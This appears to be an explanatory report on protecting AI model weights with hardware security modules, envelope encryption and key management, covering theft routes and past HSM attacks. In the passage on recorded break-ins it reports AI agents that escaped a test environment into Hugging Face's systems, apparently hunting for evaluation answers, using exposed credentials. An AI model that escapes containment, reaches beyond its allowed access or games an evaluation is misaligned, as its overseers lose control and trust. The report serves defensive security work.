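# Hardware security modules as a paid cloud service for protecting AI model weights

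## Model weights, encryption keys and likely thieves

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores encryption keys and performs cryptographic operations internally, so that other computers can use a key without reading it. Cloud providers rent HSMs to customers at several grades and prices. An AI developer can encrypt a model's files and use a rented HSM to control the decryption key. How well this protects the model depends on who the thief is and where the model is when the thief reaches it.

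### Weights and checkpoints

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's text to produce an answer. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and whatever the model has learned is stored in them. Developers save the weights to disk at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

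A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. One from the middle of training can be several times larger, because the training algorithm keeps additional running figures for every weight. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the usual reference on the subject, the research organization RAND estimated that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. RAND also argued that their size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. However, size protects the weights only where somebody caps or watches outgoing traffic, since two terabytes can leave a building in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection and in less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit one.

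A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without having to train it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of processors, a huge body of data and unpublished know-how. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model takes far less, and RAND estimated in the same report that it costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also has to know the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), but can often work that out from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stolen weights, which can be used immediately, with a stolen training method, which is valuable only to an organization with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

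A stolen model also works without the developer's restrictions. When a company offers a model through a website or a programming interface, every request passes through the company's servers, where it can filter questions, keep logs and close accounts. The weight file contains none of these controls. It does contain the model's training to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove that with further training. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, has noted that people can run models with public weights on their own computers, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. The same is true of a stolen model, and the developer cannot recall it.

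### Turning a large file into a small key

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble data. If *W* is the weight file and *K* the key, encryption produces the scrambled file *C* = E(*K*, *W*), and decryption recovers *W* = D(*K*, *C*). The scrambled file is as large as the original and looks like random noise to anyone without *K*. The most widely used method, AES, accepts keys of up to 256 bits. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too many for anyone to try them all.

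Encryption is useful here because it lets a developer protect a small key instead of a large file. A two-terabyte checkpoint is hard to lock inside a tamper-resistant device, and the developer will usually want copies of it in several places. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, about 60 billion times smaller, so the developer can keep it in such a device. If the key stays secret, a stolen copy of the encrypted file is worthless, and destroying every copy of the key makes every copy of the encrypted file unreadable.

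The drawback of encrypting the weights is that a thief who has already copied the encrypted file, perhaps from a forgotten backup, needs only the 32-byte key, and no traffic monitor will detect 32 bytes leaving. Changing the key afterwards does not protect a copy that has already been taken. The model also has to run, so some person or program must be able to have the file decrypted, and an attacker who can impersonate that person or program does not need to steal the key.

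Security engineers distinguish three conditions in which data can be:

- **At rest**, the weights sit on disks, in cloud storage or in backups. The developer can keep them encrypted the whole time.
- **In transit**, they move across a network, for example from storage to the server that will run the model. The two ends agree on a temporary key and encrypt the connection.
- **In use**, they sit in the memory of an accelerator, the specialized chip that does the model's arithmetic. Ordinary encryption stops here, because the chip has to multiply the actual numbers.

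That last condition is the hardest to meet. Some processors can isolate a running program from the rest of the machine, an approach called confidential computing, but it still needs development. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. Using confidential computing to protect weights and other components ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for the weights themselves ranked eighth.

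### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND defined five classes of attacker by *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and five matching *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, because a defence that stops an amateur may not stop an intelligence agency. Each attacker class has a rough limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class and level | Attacker | Rough ceiling for one operation | What a system at this level should achieve |
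|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely thwarts them |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely thwarts most of their moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Likely thwarts them |
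| OC4, SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | Likely thwarts most such operations |
| OC5, SL5 | The top such institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, $1 billion, decades of state infrastructure | "Could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations |

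The promise is deliberately weaker towards the bottom of the table. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The security levels are based on expert judgment. The RAND team interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. From these interviews and the literature, it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Most had already been used against real systems. The team included a few others because experts said they were new but likely, or had happened in secret. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only common defenses. The team assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose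 attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop, then adjusted the assignments through further rounds of consultation.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND calls the levels "a rough tool" for calibration, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The attacker classes take into account the number of people and months in an operation, but AI agents can now do some of a hacking team's work, so a lower class can probably carry out attacks once typical of a higher one.

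### Four routes to the weights

RAND sorted its 38 vectors into nine categories. For someone deciding what to do about keys, four broader groups are more convenient.

A thief may copy the checkpoint from storage or a backup, for example from a misconfigured storage account, a discarded disk or a spare copy that someone made for convenience and forgot. A single unprotected copy is enough to expose the weights, however well the other copies are protected.

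**Stolen credentials and insiders.** These thieves use an authorized user's access. Some trick an employee into giving up a password, or find an exposed login, and then widen the access it gives them. Others bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Their activity on the storage system looks much like normal work. The interviewed experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

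An attacker can exploit a software flaw to run code on a live server that handles the weights, or on a machine that gives access to that server. The flaw may be an old one. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. AI systems add other flaws, in machine-learning software and in tools that can be tricked into running code hidden in a prompt.

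Physical and supply-chain attacks range from a doctored USB cable, which costs $180 and can give full remote control of a device, to an armed break-in. They also include reading secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions and planting a backdoor in a chip or software library before the developer installs it. Several of these methods are realistic only for states.

Keeping encryption keys in an HSM can prevent a thief from reading stolen encrypted storage and backups. It can also limit and record what insiders, or attackers with stolen credentials, can decrypt. It does little against an attacker who controls a server that already holds decrypted weights, or who has tampered with that server's hardware.

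Two of RAND's attack vectors, model extraction and distillation, fit none of these groups. The attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct its weights or train an imitation. No encryption key is involved because the attacker doesn't take a file.

### Recorded leaks and break-ins

The best-known losses of weights began with people who had permission to hold them. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing Meta and the French company Mistral. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later a copy was circulating on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to an employee of a customer with early access. An HSM in the developer's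 cloud account would have made no difference in either case, because the developer had already handed over the weights in usable form.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes a break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, the company found an intruder using its internal credentials. The intruder had read settings from customers' evaluation jobs, including access keys that customers had stored there as secrets. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On November 9, after an outside investigation, it reported that the intruder had also reached datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts.

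A second intrusion followed on October 24. It came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and it exposed tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks links the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, so the weights may not have been the intruders' main target.

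Encrypted storage would have protected those weights only if the intruder's valid credentials lacked permission to decrypt them. Cloud storage commonly decrypts a file automatically for any account with the right permissions. Valid credentials also tend to set off few alarms. David reports that Uber, one of the affected customers, said the attacker used Fireworks' own login to read drivers' license data without triggering Uber's alerts.

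Intruders who break into a company that stores models do not always steal weights. In July 2026 intruders entered part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. The intruders were AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had been testing them in a closed environment, and they escaped through a previously unknown flaw, apparently to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. They also used login credentials that people had left exposed.

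The public record almost certainly understates the problem, especially theft by states. A leak becomes public when the leaker posts the model on a forum, and a hosting company with thousands of customers has to notify them of a breach. But a state that copies a checkpoint has good reason to keep it secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

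## How a hardware security module guards a key

Banks were the first big buyers of HSMs. In the 1970s they had to check customers' PINs at cash machines, and they expected commercial operating systems to remain too weak to protect the PINs from bank insiders. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) credits the engineer Mikhail Atalla with the idea of managing the PINs in a sealed black box. An AI developer has a similar problem, because many employees administer the servers that store and run its models. The security engineer Ryan Hurst writes in *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* that the usual goal is to control who and what can use a key, so that access to the server does not automatically give access to the key.

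A modern HSM is usually a circuit board that plugs into a server, or a rack-mounted appliance with such a board inside. Aumasson and Majeri (2024) stress in *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets* that only the inner module is the actual HSM. The rest of the appliance is closer to an ordinary computer that relays requests.

### Creating and using a key

A key starts as random bits. A circuit in the HSM samples physical noise, and an algorithm turns the samples into as many bits as the key needs, up to 256 for AES. If those bits were predictable, a thief could guess the key without touching the HSM. Certified hardware has had this fault, as in the ROCA flaw of 2017, which the security blog 808bits recalls in *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026). Since at least 2012, chips made by Infineon had been producing RSA keys (pairs with one public and one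 private half) with a hidden pattern that let an attacker work out the private half from the public one.

The HSM stores the new key in its own memory and gives outside programs only a handle, a reference number that is useless anywhere else. The unencrypted key should never cross the boundary of the module. Programs use it by sending commands, most often through PKCS#11, a standard interface that most HSM makers support. A decryption goes roughly like this:

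1. The program logs in to its partition, a section of the HSM with its own keys and users.
2. It looks up the key by name and receives the handle.
3. It sends the handle, the encrypted data and a command to decrypt.
4. The HSM checks that the key's settings allow decryption, does the calculation internally and returns the result.

Two of those settings determine whether the key can leave the HSM. A key marked *sensitive* cannot leave in readable form, and one marked *non-extractable* cannot leave through the ordinary export command, even encrypted under another key. The person who creates the key chooses the settings, and a careless choice can undo the protection, so Aumasson and Majeri recommend writing code that runs on the HSM and stops if any key has looser settings than it should.

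These protections do not stop an attacker who has stolen the credentials of a program that calls the HSM. Aumasson and Majeri warn that the device will not filter the attacker's requests. Companies can limit the damage by giving each program only the operations it needs, and by keeping logs and reviewing them in time to respond.

HSMs are also slow and have little storage. Aumasson and Majeri worked with a message limit of about two megabytes, so a two-terabyte checkpoint would take about a million messages. Another machine therefore has to encrypt and decrypt the weights.

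### Tamper sensors, backups and firmware

In the earliest HSMs, opening the lid tripped a switch that cut power to the memory holding the keys. This stopped a casual thief, but a maintenance engineer could disable the switch on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, according to Anderson, better products set the core of the device in a solid block of epoxy, so that an intruder had to cut or drill. Patient attackers could scrape the epoxy away, so manufacturers added a sensing mesh. The core of the IBM 4758, the leading commercial model of the early 2000s, was wrapped in a sheet with four overlapping zigzag circuits, and breaking any of them erased the keys.

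An attacker might also try to stop the erasure from working by cooling the device. Below about −20 °C, the type of memory that HSMs use for keys can keep its contents for several seconds after losing power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it can keep them for minutes. Good devices therefore have temperature alarms, and some also have radiation alarms. But shipping can set off a temperature alarm, because aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that had apparently erased themselves before they arrived.

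An HSM that erases its keys when disturbed needs a backup, because a power fault or a technician's mistake could otherwise leave the developer unable to decrypt a checkpoint. To make a copy, the HSM encrypts the key under a second key that it shares with another HSM, and only the encrypted version travels between them. Commonly, several employees each hold one part of the shared key, and the HSMs combine the parts internally, so no employee ever has the whole key.

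Anderson reports that bank managers often avoided the bother of such rules by handing all the parts of the key to the visiting engineer. One dishonest engineer had the managers type their parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke.

An HSM runs its own software, called firmware, and anyone who can replace the firmware can make the device reveal its keys. Manufacturers therefore sign each update with a private key, and the HSM checks the signature before installing the update. The owner has to trust the manufacturer's signing key and the code that checks the signature. Aumasson and Majeri add that the firmware is generally not open source, which makes it hard for outsiders to review, and that it may lack standard exploit defenses that ordinary operating systems have had for years.

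### Keys in server memory and in a TPM

On an ordinary server, an encryption program keeps its key in main memory as plain bytes. An administrator, or an intruder who gains an administrator's rights, can read those bytes, and they may end up in a crash report or a snapshot of the machine. They also remain in memory briefly after the power is turned off. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues demonstrated the "cold boot" attack by chilling a computer's memory and restarting the machine, and they often recovered its disk-encryption keys.

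A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip built into most modern computers. It can hold keys and check that the machine has started with the right software before releasing one. It serves a single machine and costs far less than an HSM. A TPM usually guards the disk's encryption key until startup, then passes it to main memory so that the processor can decrypt the disk. Anderson points out that an attacker who can read the memory can then read the key. An HSM can avoid this by doing the decryption itself. For model weights, this solves only part of the problem, because the key that decrypts the huge file still has to reach the server that decrypts it.

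### The four FIPS levels

Buyers can rarely test a tamper mesh themselves, so they rely on certificates. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which include software as well as HSMs. Its requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which sorts modules into four security levels.

| FIPS level | What it requires physically |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components, with no special protection against tampering |
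| 2 | An opaque casing, and seals or coatings that show afterwards that somebody has tampered with it |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, sensors that erase the keys when somebody opens a cover or door, and either protection against abnormal temperature and voltage or tests showing that they do not compromise the device |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that erase the keys on intrusion from any direction, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and defenses against deliberately induced faults |

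Login rules also get stricter at higher levels. FIPS level 1 requires no login, level 3 requires a separate identity for each user, and level 4 requires more than one proof of identity. Most certified HSMs are at FIPS level 3.

The step from FIPS level 3 to level 4 is larger than the numbering suggests, because IBM's engineers originally proposed six levels and the US government adopted only the lowest three and the highest. Under older versions of the standard, Anderson writes, experts could often break level 3 devices easily, and many of the better commercial HSMs fell between levels 3 and 4. A buyer who sees "level 3" on a data sheet therefore cannot tell whether the device barely qualifies or comes close to level 4.

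FIPS levels do not correspond to RAND's security levels, despite the similar numbers, because a FIPS level describes only one device. A developer could buy a FIPS level 4 HSM and still leave the weights in an unencrypted backup that an amateur could copy.

### What validation covers, and the 2026 changeover

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, run jointly by the US standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, issues the certificates. A manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the program reviews the laboratory's report. The tests check, among other things, whether the module implements approved algorithms correctly, can erase its keys and has a casing that meets the physical requirements. According to 808bits, validation does not cover the application that calls the module, the rules about who may use which key, the people who hold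 the credentials or how they loaded the first keys.

A certificate applies to a particular firmware version in a particular configuration, and over time owners change both. A sales engineer at one large HSM maker told 808bits that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs run them with the certified mode switched off. This is one unnamed employee's estimate, but even a much lower figure would mean that many companies pay for a certificate that doesn't cover the way they run their HSMs.

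Validation is also slow, which can delay repairs. Fixing a flaw changes the firmware, so the manufacturer may need a new certificate. In the meantime, it can sell the repaired version without one or keep selling the certified version with the flaw. Hurst (2026) gives an example of the delay for software in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* The widely used OpenSSL library released a version with new algorithms in April 2025, and its certificate followed about 19 months later.

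On September 21, 2026, all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a "historical" list, according to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026). This did not make the devices easier to break, and the two standards have few major technical differences, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. US federal agencies may still use the older devices in existing systems, but not in new ones. This restriction matters because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page tells agencies to treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

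An AI company that encrypts its own weights does not have to follow these rules, but a cloud provider that sells to the government does. Many providers did not have a replacement ready. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US program that approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing, compared with 614 that had full FIPS 140-3 certification. FedRAMP let providers switch to a certified FIPS 140-3 module, stay on the old one, or switch early to a new one still awaiting its certificate. A provider that took either of the last two options had to record the decision as an open vulnerability.

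The backlog also affects preparations for quantum computers, which could eventually break the public-key methods that HSMs use to exchange keys and check signatures. AES with 256-bit keys should remain secure. Hurst found that in December 2026 only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered at least one of the two main replacement algorithms, and six of those 23 were for HSMs.

### How HSMs have failed

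Anderson and his students spent years attacking the IBM 4758, the first commercial device to reach the top level of the original FIPS standard. They extracted keys by sending commands that the device's software accepted, but never found a way through its hardware.

*API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that an attacker could get around a security processor's rules by sending it valid commands in an order its designers had not expected. Anderson later attributed most of the flaws to the banking software's need to support commands from older equipment. In *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of the University of Cambridge turned the idea into a practical attack on IBM's banking software. It required one insider with physical access and one of the permissions for loading keys, about 20 minutes with the device, a $995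 circuit board and about two days of computing. They later cut data collection to a single 10-minute session. The attack recovered every exportable key the software held, including keys from which a thief could calculate customers' PINs.

IBM released a corrected version in February 2002 that divided the work of loading and checking a key, so that one person could no longer subvert it alone. Customers could turn the corrections off if they were upgrading for other reasons. Todd Arnold of IBM wrote on a security mailing list (2002) that nobody had reported a real theft by this method. The attack's computing stage depended on the short keys of the time and would not work against 256-bit AES. The case is still relevant to certification, because the 4758's hardware had passed at FIPS level 4 and its operating system at level 3, but nobody had validated the banking software whose commands exposed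 the keys.

The 2019 attack by Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, was worse because it needed neither an insider nor a login to the HSM. Ledger's security team, the Donjon, assumed that an attacker had taken over the server in which the HSM was installed, as an intruder in an AI company's network might. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* reports 14 vulnerabilities, some of which let the team run its own code inside the device. The team could then copy every secret key, make future keys predictable and install a backdoor that survived updates. The tamper sensors did not help because the team never opened the device. The HSM ran a version of the Linux kernel from 2009, and Ledger thought the lack of modern software defenses had probably made the attack easier.

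Gemalto, the manufacturer, confirmed that the affected model was its SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2. CERT-EU, the EU's computer emergency team, noted in *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) that the model was certified to FIPS 140-2 level 3. Ledger had told Gemalto of the holes about a year before publishing, and a firmware update closed them. However, the update would not have removed a backdoor already installed, and CERT-EU thought it plausible that some HSMs in critical infrastructure contained one.

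EUCLEAK, published in 2024, exploited another Infineon fault. An attacker who had the device and could measure its electromagnetic emissions could recover private signing keys. The fault affected the YubiHSM 2 FIPS, a small HSM from Yubico. According to 808bits, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 top-level security evaluations. Owners of affected YubiKeys, Yubico's login keys, could not update the firmware and had to replace the hardware. The flaw was in a signature algorithm, so it did not expose the kind of AES keys that encrypt weights.

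The most serious recent case involves Entrust's nShield appliances, which are small servers that contain an HSM board. Penetration testers found several ways to get into the server with physical access. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports in *CVE-2025-59703* (2025) that one of them let an attacker reach the internal components without leaving signs of tampering. That flaw received a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Entrust states in *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) that the testers did not reach the HSM board or its keys, that no customer had reported an attack, and that a software update blocks attacks through the front USB port. In *CVE-2025-59701*, the US vulnerability database NVD lists firmware 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 as the first unaffected versions.

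Entrust also argues that customers are supposed to keep these appliances in physically secure rooms. A secure room helps against a burglar, but less against a technician who works in it or someone who intercepts the appliance on its way there. An attacker who controls the outer server may benefit even without the keys, because every program that uses the HSM sends its requests through that server.

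## Encrypting stored weights and controlling who can decrypt them

Because an HSM cannot process a whole checkpoint, developers use two keys, a method called envelope encryption. An ordinary server encrypts the weights with a *data key*, and the HSM encrypts the data key with a *wrapping key* that stays inside the device. Cloud customers usually reach the HSM through a key management service (KMS), which creates keys, checks whether a caller may use them, and logs the requests.

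### Splitting up a 2 TB checkpoint

The KMS run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accepts at most 4,096 bytes in one request to encrypt with a symmetric key. A 32-byte data key fits within that limit, but a 2 TB checkpoint would take about 488 million requests. At 10,000 requests a second, encryption would take more than 13 hours, and every server that loaded the model would need as many requests to decrypt it.

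The server encrypts the weights themselves, most often with AES-GCM, which uses AES to encrypt a counter and combines the resulting stream of random-looking bytes with the data. Each counter value covers 16 bytes. The counter has 32 bits and two of its values can't be used for data, so one encryption can cover at most (2³² − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes, or about 68.7 GB. Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, cites this limit from SP 800-38D, NIST's specification of AES-GCM, to correct an internet standard that had set it one byte too high. Past the limit, the counter would repeat and produce the same stream again. A thief could then combine two blocks encrypted with the same part of the stream to cancel it out and learn how the weights in the two blocks differ.

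Dividing 2 TB by 68.7 GB gives 29.1, so the server has to split the checkpoint into at least 30 pieces. Each piece needs its own starting value, because reusing one under the same key also repeats the stream. NIST limits programs that choose starting values at random to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) encryptions per key, far more than 30 pieces require.

Most software encrypts data in pieces much smaller than 68 GB. AES-GCM produces a 16-byte tag for each piece, which the server can use to detect any change to the data. The server should check the tag before using any of the piece, which is awkward when the piece is 68 GB. AWS's encryption library for customers splits data into numbered 4 KB frames by default. A 2 TB checkpoint becomes about 488 million frames, whose tags add about 8 GB. The library can encrypt up to 17.6 TB this way under one key, which leaves room for the larger checkpoints saved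 during training.

A model file is already divided into tensors, the tables of numbers that make up the model. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends a popular file format so that each tensor has its own data key. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 707 tensors, this added only 178 KB to the file. Decrypting a tensor of about 300 MB took 0.055 seconds. At that rate, one machine would decrypt 2 TB in about six minutes. In one of the two software setups tested, loading Qwen3-32B took 95 seconds with encryption and 41 without, a larger difference than the decryption rate suggests. Most of the extra time went to copying data in memory, so better software could probably eliminate much of it.

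Two features of CryptoTensors suit a small company better than a frontier developer. Users can encrypt only some of the tensors to save time, but RAND warns that a thief who gets a quarter of some models' weights might already have dangerous capabilities. The format also leaves tensor names and shapes readable so that ordinary software can navigate the file, which reveals much of the model's architecture to a thief without a key.

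### Writing and reading the file

Let *W* be the weights, *K* the data key and *M* the wrapping key. AWS's *Generate data keys* describes a procedure that, for a checkpoint, goes as follows:

1. The server asks the KMS for a new data key under *M*. It receives *K* in plaintext, and a wrapped copy, E(*M*, *K*).
2. The server encrypts the weights with *K*, piece by piece, to get E(*K*, *W*).
3. It erases *K* from its memory as soon as possible.
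4. It stores the encrypted weights and the wrapped copy of *K* together.

To read the checkpoint, a server sends the wrapped copy of *K* back to the KMS. If the server has permission, an HSM unwraps *K* and the KMS returns it in plaintext. The server decrypts the weights, then erases *K*.

Storing the wrapped key beside the weights is safe as long as *M* is secret, and it is convenient because a backup of the weights can include the key. The developer is responsible for the data keys. AWS does not store or track them, so it cannot help a developer who loses the wrapped copy.

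### Changing keys after a leak

Many companies replace, or *rotate*, their wrapping keys every year, which adds only limited protection. When a customer turns on automatic rotation, AWS keeps all the earlier versions of the wrapping key until the customer deletes the key, since only the version that wrapped a data key can unwrap it. The new version applies only to new data keys, so existing disk volumes, snapshots and checkpoints stay encrypted under the old one. AWS presents rotation mainly as something contracts or regulations may require, because a wrapping key that never leaves an HSM has few opportunities to leak.

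A developer who has reason to distrust a wrapping key can rewrap the data keys. The HSM decrypts each data key with the old wrapping key and encrypts it with a new one. For 30 data keys, this means processing 960 bytes, while the 2 TB of encrypted weights do not change. The developer must then destroy the old wrapping key, because it can still decrypt old wrapped copies of the data keys in backups.

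AWS warns customers that key rotation "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key." If a data key leaks, the developer has to decrypt the weights and encrypt them again under a new data key.

| What the thief has | Rewrapping the data keys and destroying the old wrapping key | Re-encrypting the weights under new data keys |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights and wrapped data keys | Makes the stolen wrapped keys permanently useless | Adds nothing |
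| A plaintext data key, but no encrypted weights | No effect | Works if the developer also deletes every old copy |
| A plaintext data key and the encrypted weights | No effect | No effect on the stolen copy |
| The wrapping key | Works if the thief never obtains an old wrapped data key | Works if the thief never obtains the old encrypted weights |

One machine can re-encrypt 2 TB in minutes, or in about an hour at worst. Finding every old copy is harder. RAND's SL2 allows researchers to copy the weights to other servers, provided that the company either blocks improper copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't simply make another copy. A company that meets only SL2 may not know whether it has re-encrypted every copy.

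### Destroying a key, and losing one

Destroying a wrapping key makes all the weights that depend on it unreadable, including backups the developer has forgotten or can no longer reach. This is far quicker than wiping disks in several data centers, but it works only if no plaintext copy of the data key or the weights survives. A server already running the model has decrypted both and will keep running after the wrapping key is gone. The developer also needs a separate wrapping key for each model, since destroying a shared key would make the other models unreadable too.

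Accidentally deleting a key can be just as permanent as deleting it on purpose, and losing one key could waste an entire training run. AWS therefore schedules deletions instead of carrying them out at once. During the waiting period, customers can cancel the deletion, and they can set an alarm for any attempt to use the key. AWS notes that accounts with full administrator rights can schedule deletions without additional permission. An intruder who took over such an account could demand a ransom by threatening to destroy the keys.

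Customers can generate a wrapping key themselves and import it, which lets them keep a spare copy elsewhere, but they then have to guard that copy. An older post on community.aws, a site for AWS users, warned that importing new key material discarded the old material, so customers could no longer unwrap their earlier data keys.

A developer can take the simple precaution of wrapping each data key twice, under wrapping keys in two separate HSMs, so that the weights can still be decrypted if either HSM is lost. This takes a few hundred bytes per data key. It also gives a thief two places to attack, and the developer has to destroy both wrapping keys to erase the model.

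### Algorithms for wrapping the data key

For stored weights, the simplest choice is to wrap the data key with AES-256 as well. AWS does this with its standard symmetric keys. Before each encryption, AWS combines the wrapping key with a random 128-bit number to make a one-time key, so a customer can safely use one wrapping key far more than 2³² times.

Public-key wrapping is useful when whoever encrypts the data key should not be able to decrypt it, or when the two sides share no secret. Anyone can encrypt the data key with the recipient's public key, but decrypting it requires the recipient's private key. *Tessera* (2026), a design for delivering encrypted models to customers' devices, wraps the data key with a 2,048-bit or 4,096-bit RSA key whose private half is built into the device's chip.

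RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number, and NIST no longer allows US federal agencies to protect data with RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits. If a well-funded thief may have copied a data key wrapped with 1,024-bit RSA, the developer should assume the thief can recover the key, and should re-encrypt the weights with a new data key as well as change the wrapping key.

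By NIST's usual estimates, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, the smallest RSA size AWS lists for encryption, takes about four billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key (about 2¹¹² operations compared with 2⁸⁰). Better algorithms could reduce that margin.

A thief could also copy the encrypted weights and the RSA-wrapped key today and wait for a quantum computer large enough to break RSA. By then the model might be obsolete as a product, but any dangerous knowledge in it might still be usable. Wrapping the key with AES-256 instead avoids this problem. If a developer needs a public-key method, the main replacement for RSA is ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024.

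Even when AES is used to wrap the data key, public-key methods still protect the connection over which the KMS sends the plaintext data key to the server. Someone who recorded that connection could eventually recover the key. AWS offers a hybrid connection to its KMS that combines a conventional method with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

### What a caller with valid credentials can get

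A thief usually has easier ways to get the weights than breaking the encryption. With a server's stolen login, the thief can send the HSM the same commands as the server. An ordinary server needs the data key to decrypt the weights, so the HSM answers these commands with the key in plaintext.

One successful request can be enough, because the data key still works after the developer cancels the stolen credential, and the thief can decrypt the weights on a private computer without contacting the KMS again. Data keys are too small for limits on outgoing data to stop them. One way RAND suggests to let researchers run their own code near the weights is a server that sends out no more than 400 KB an hour, which is enough for 12,500 data keys. The limit is useful only if the researchers' code cannot read the data key.

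The design of the key service affects how much a single request can decrypt. In CryptoTensors, a key server checks the request and then sends the master key to the loading program. That key unwraps the data keys for every tensor in the file, and for any other file that uses the same master key. In AWS's arrangement, the wrapping key stays in the HSM and each request unwraps one data key. A thief who wants several models has to make several requests, and each one leaves a record. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the key server was trustworthy, and their design does not cover how to protect it.

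The value of further controls depends on what the thief starts with. Suppose a thief copies a *bucket*, a container for files in cloud storage, that somebody made public by mistake. If the developer encrypted the weights before uploading them, encryption alone stops the thief, who has the encrypted files and wrapped keys but no permission to use the KMS. Many customers instead let the storage service encrypt the weights. A thief who then copies the bucket through an account with permission to decrypt receives the plaintext weights without handling a key.

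A thief is more dangerous with a stolen *service credential*, the login that a production server uses to identify itself to the KMS. Servers keep these credentials in settings files and memory, where intruders look for them. Intruders can sometimes forge a login instead, as they did in 2023 with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The most dangerous thief is an administrator of the company's cloud account, or an intruder who has taken over that administrator's account.

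| Control | Thief with a stolen service credential | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Block use from outside the company's network | Can rewrite the rules |
| Separation of duties | Limits the theft to what one service can decrypt | Blocks one who controls the keys or the files, but not both |
| Approval by several people | Little effect, because servers decrypt automatically | Blocks one acting alone |
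| Logs and alerts | May reveal the theft, usually too late to prevent it | The same, if somebody else controls the logs |

### Access rules and separate duties

In AWS, permission to use a wrapping key can come from a policy attached to the key, a policy attached to the caller's account, or a *grant*, which passes specific permissions to another account or service. A developer has to check all three to know who can decrypt a checkpoint. Sensible rules might limit research servers to decrypting research models and allow only production servers to decrypt the production model. The rules can also require requests to come through the company's private network, or the calling machine to supply a signed statement of the software it is running.

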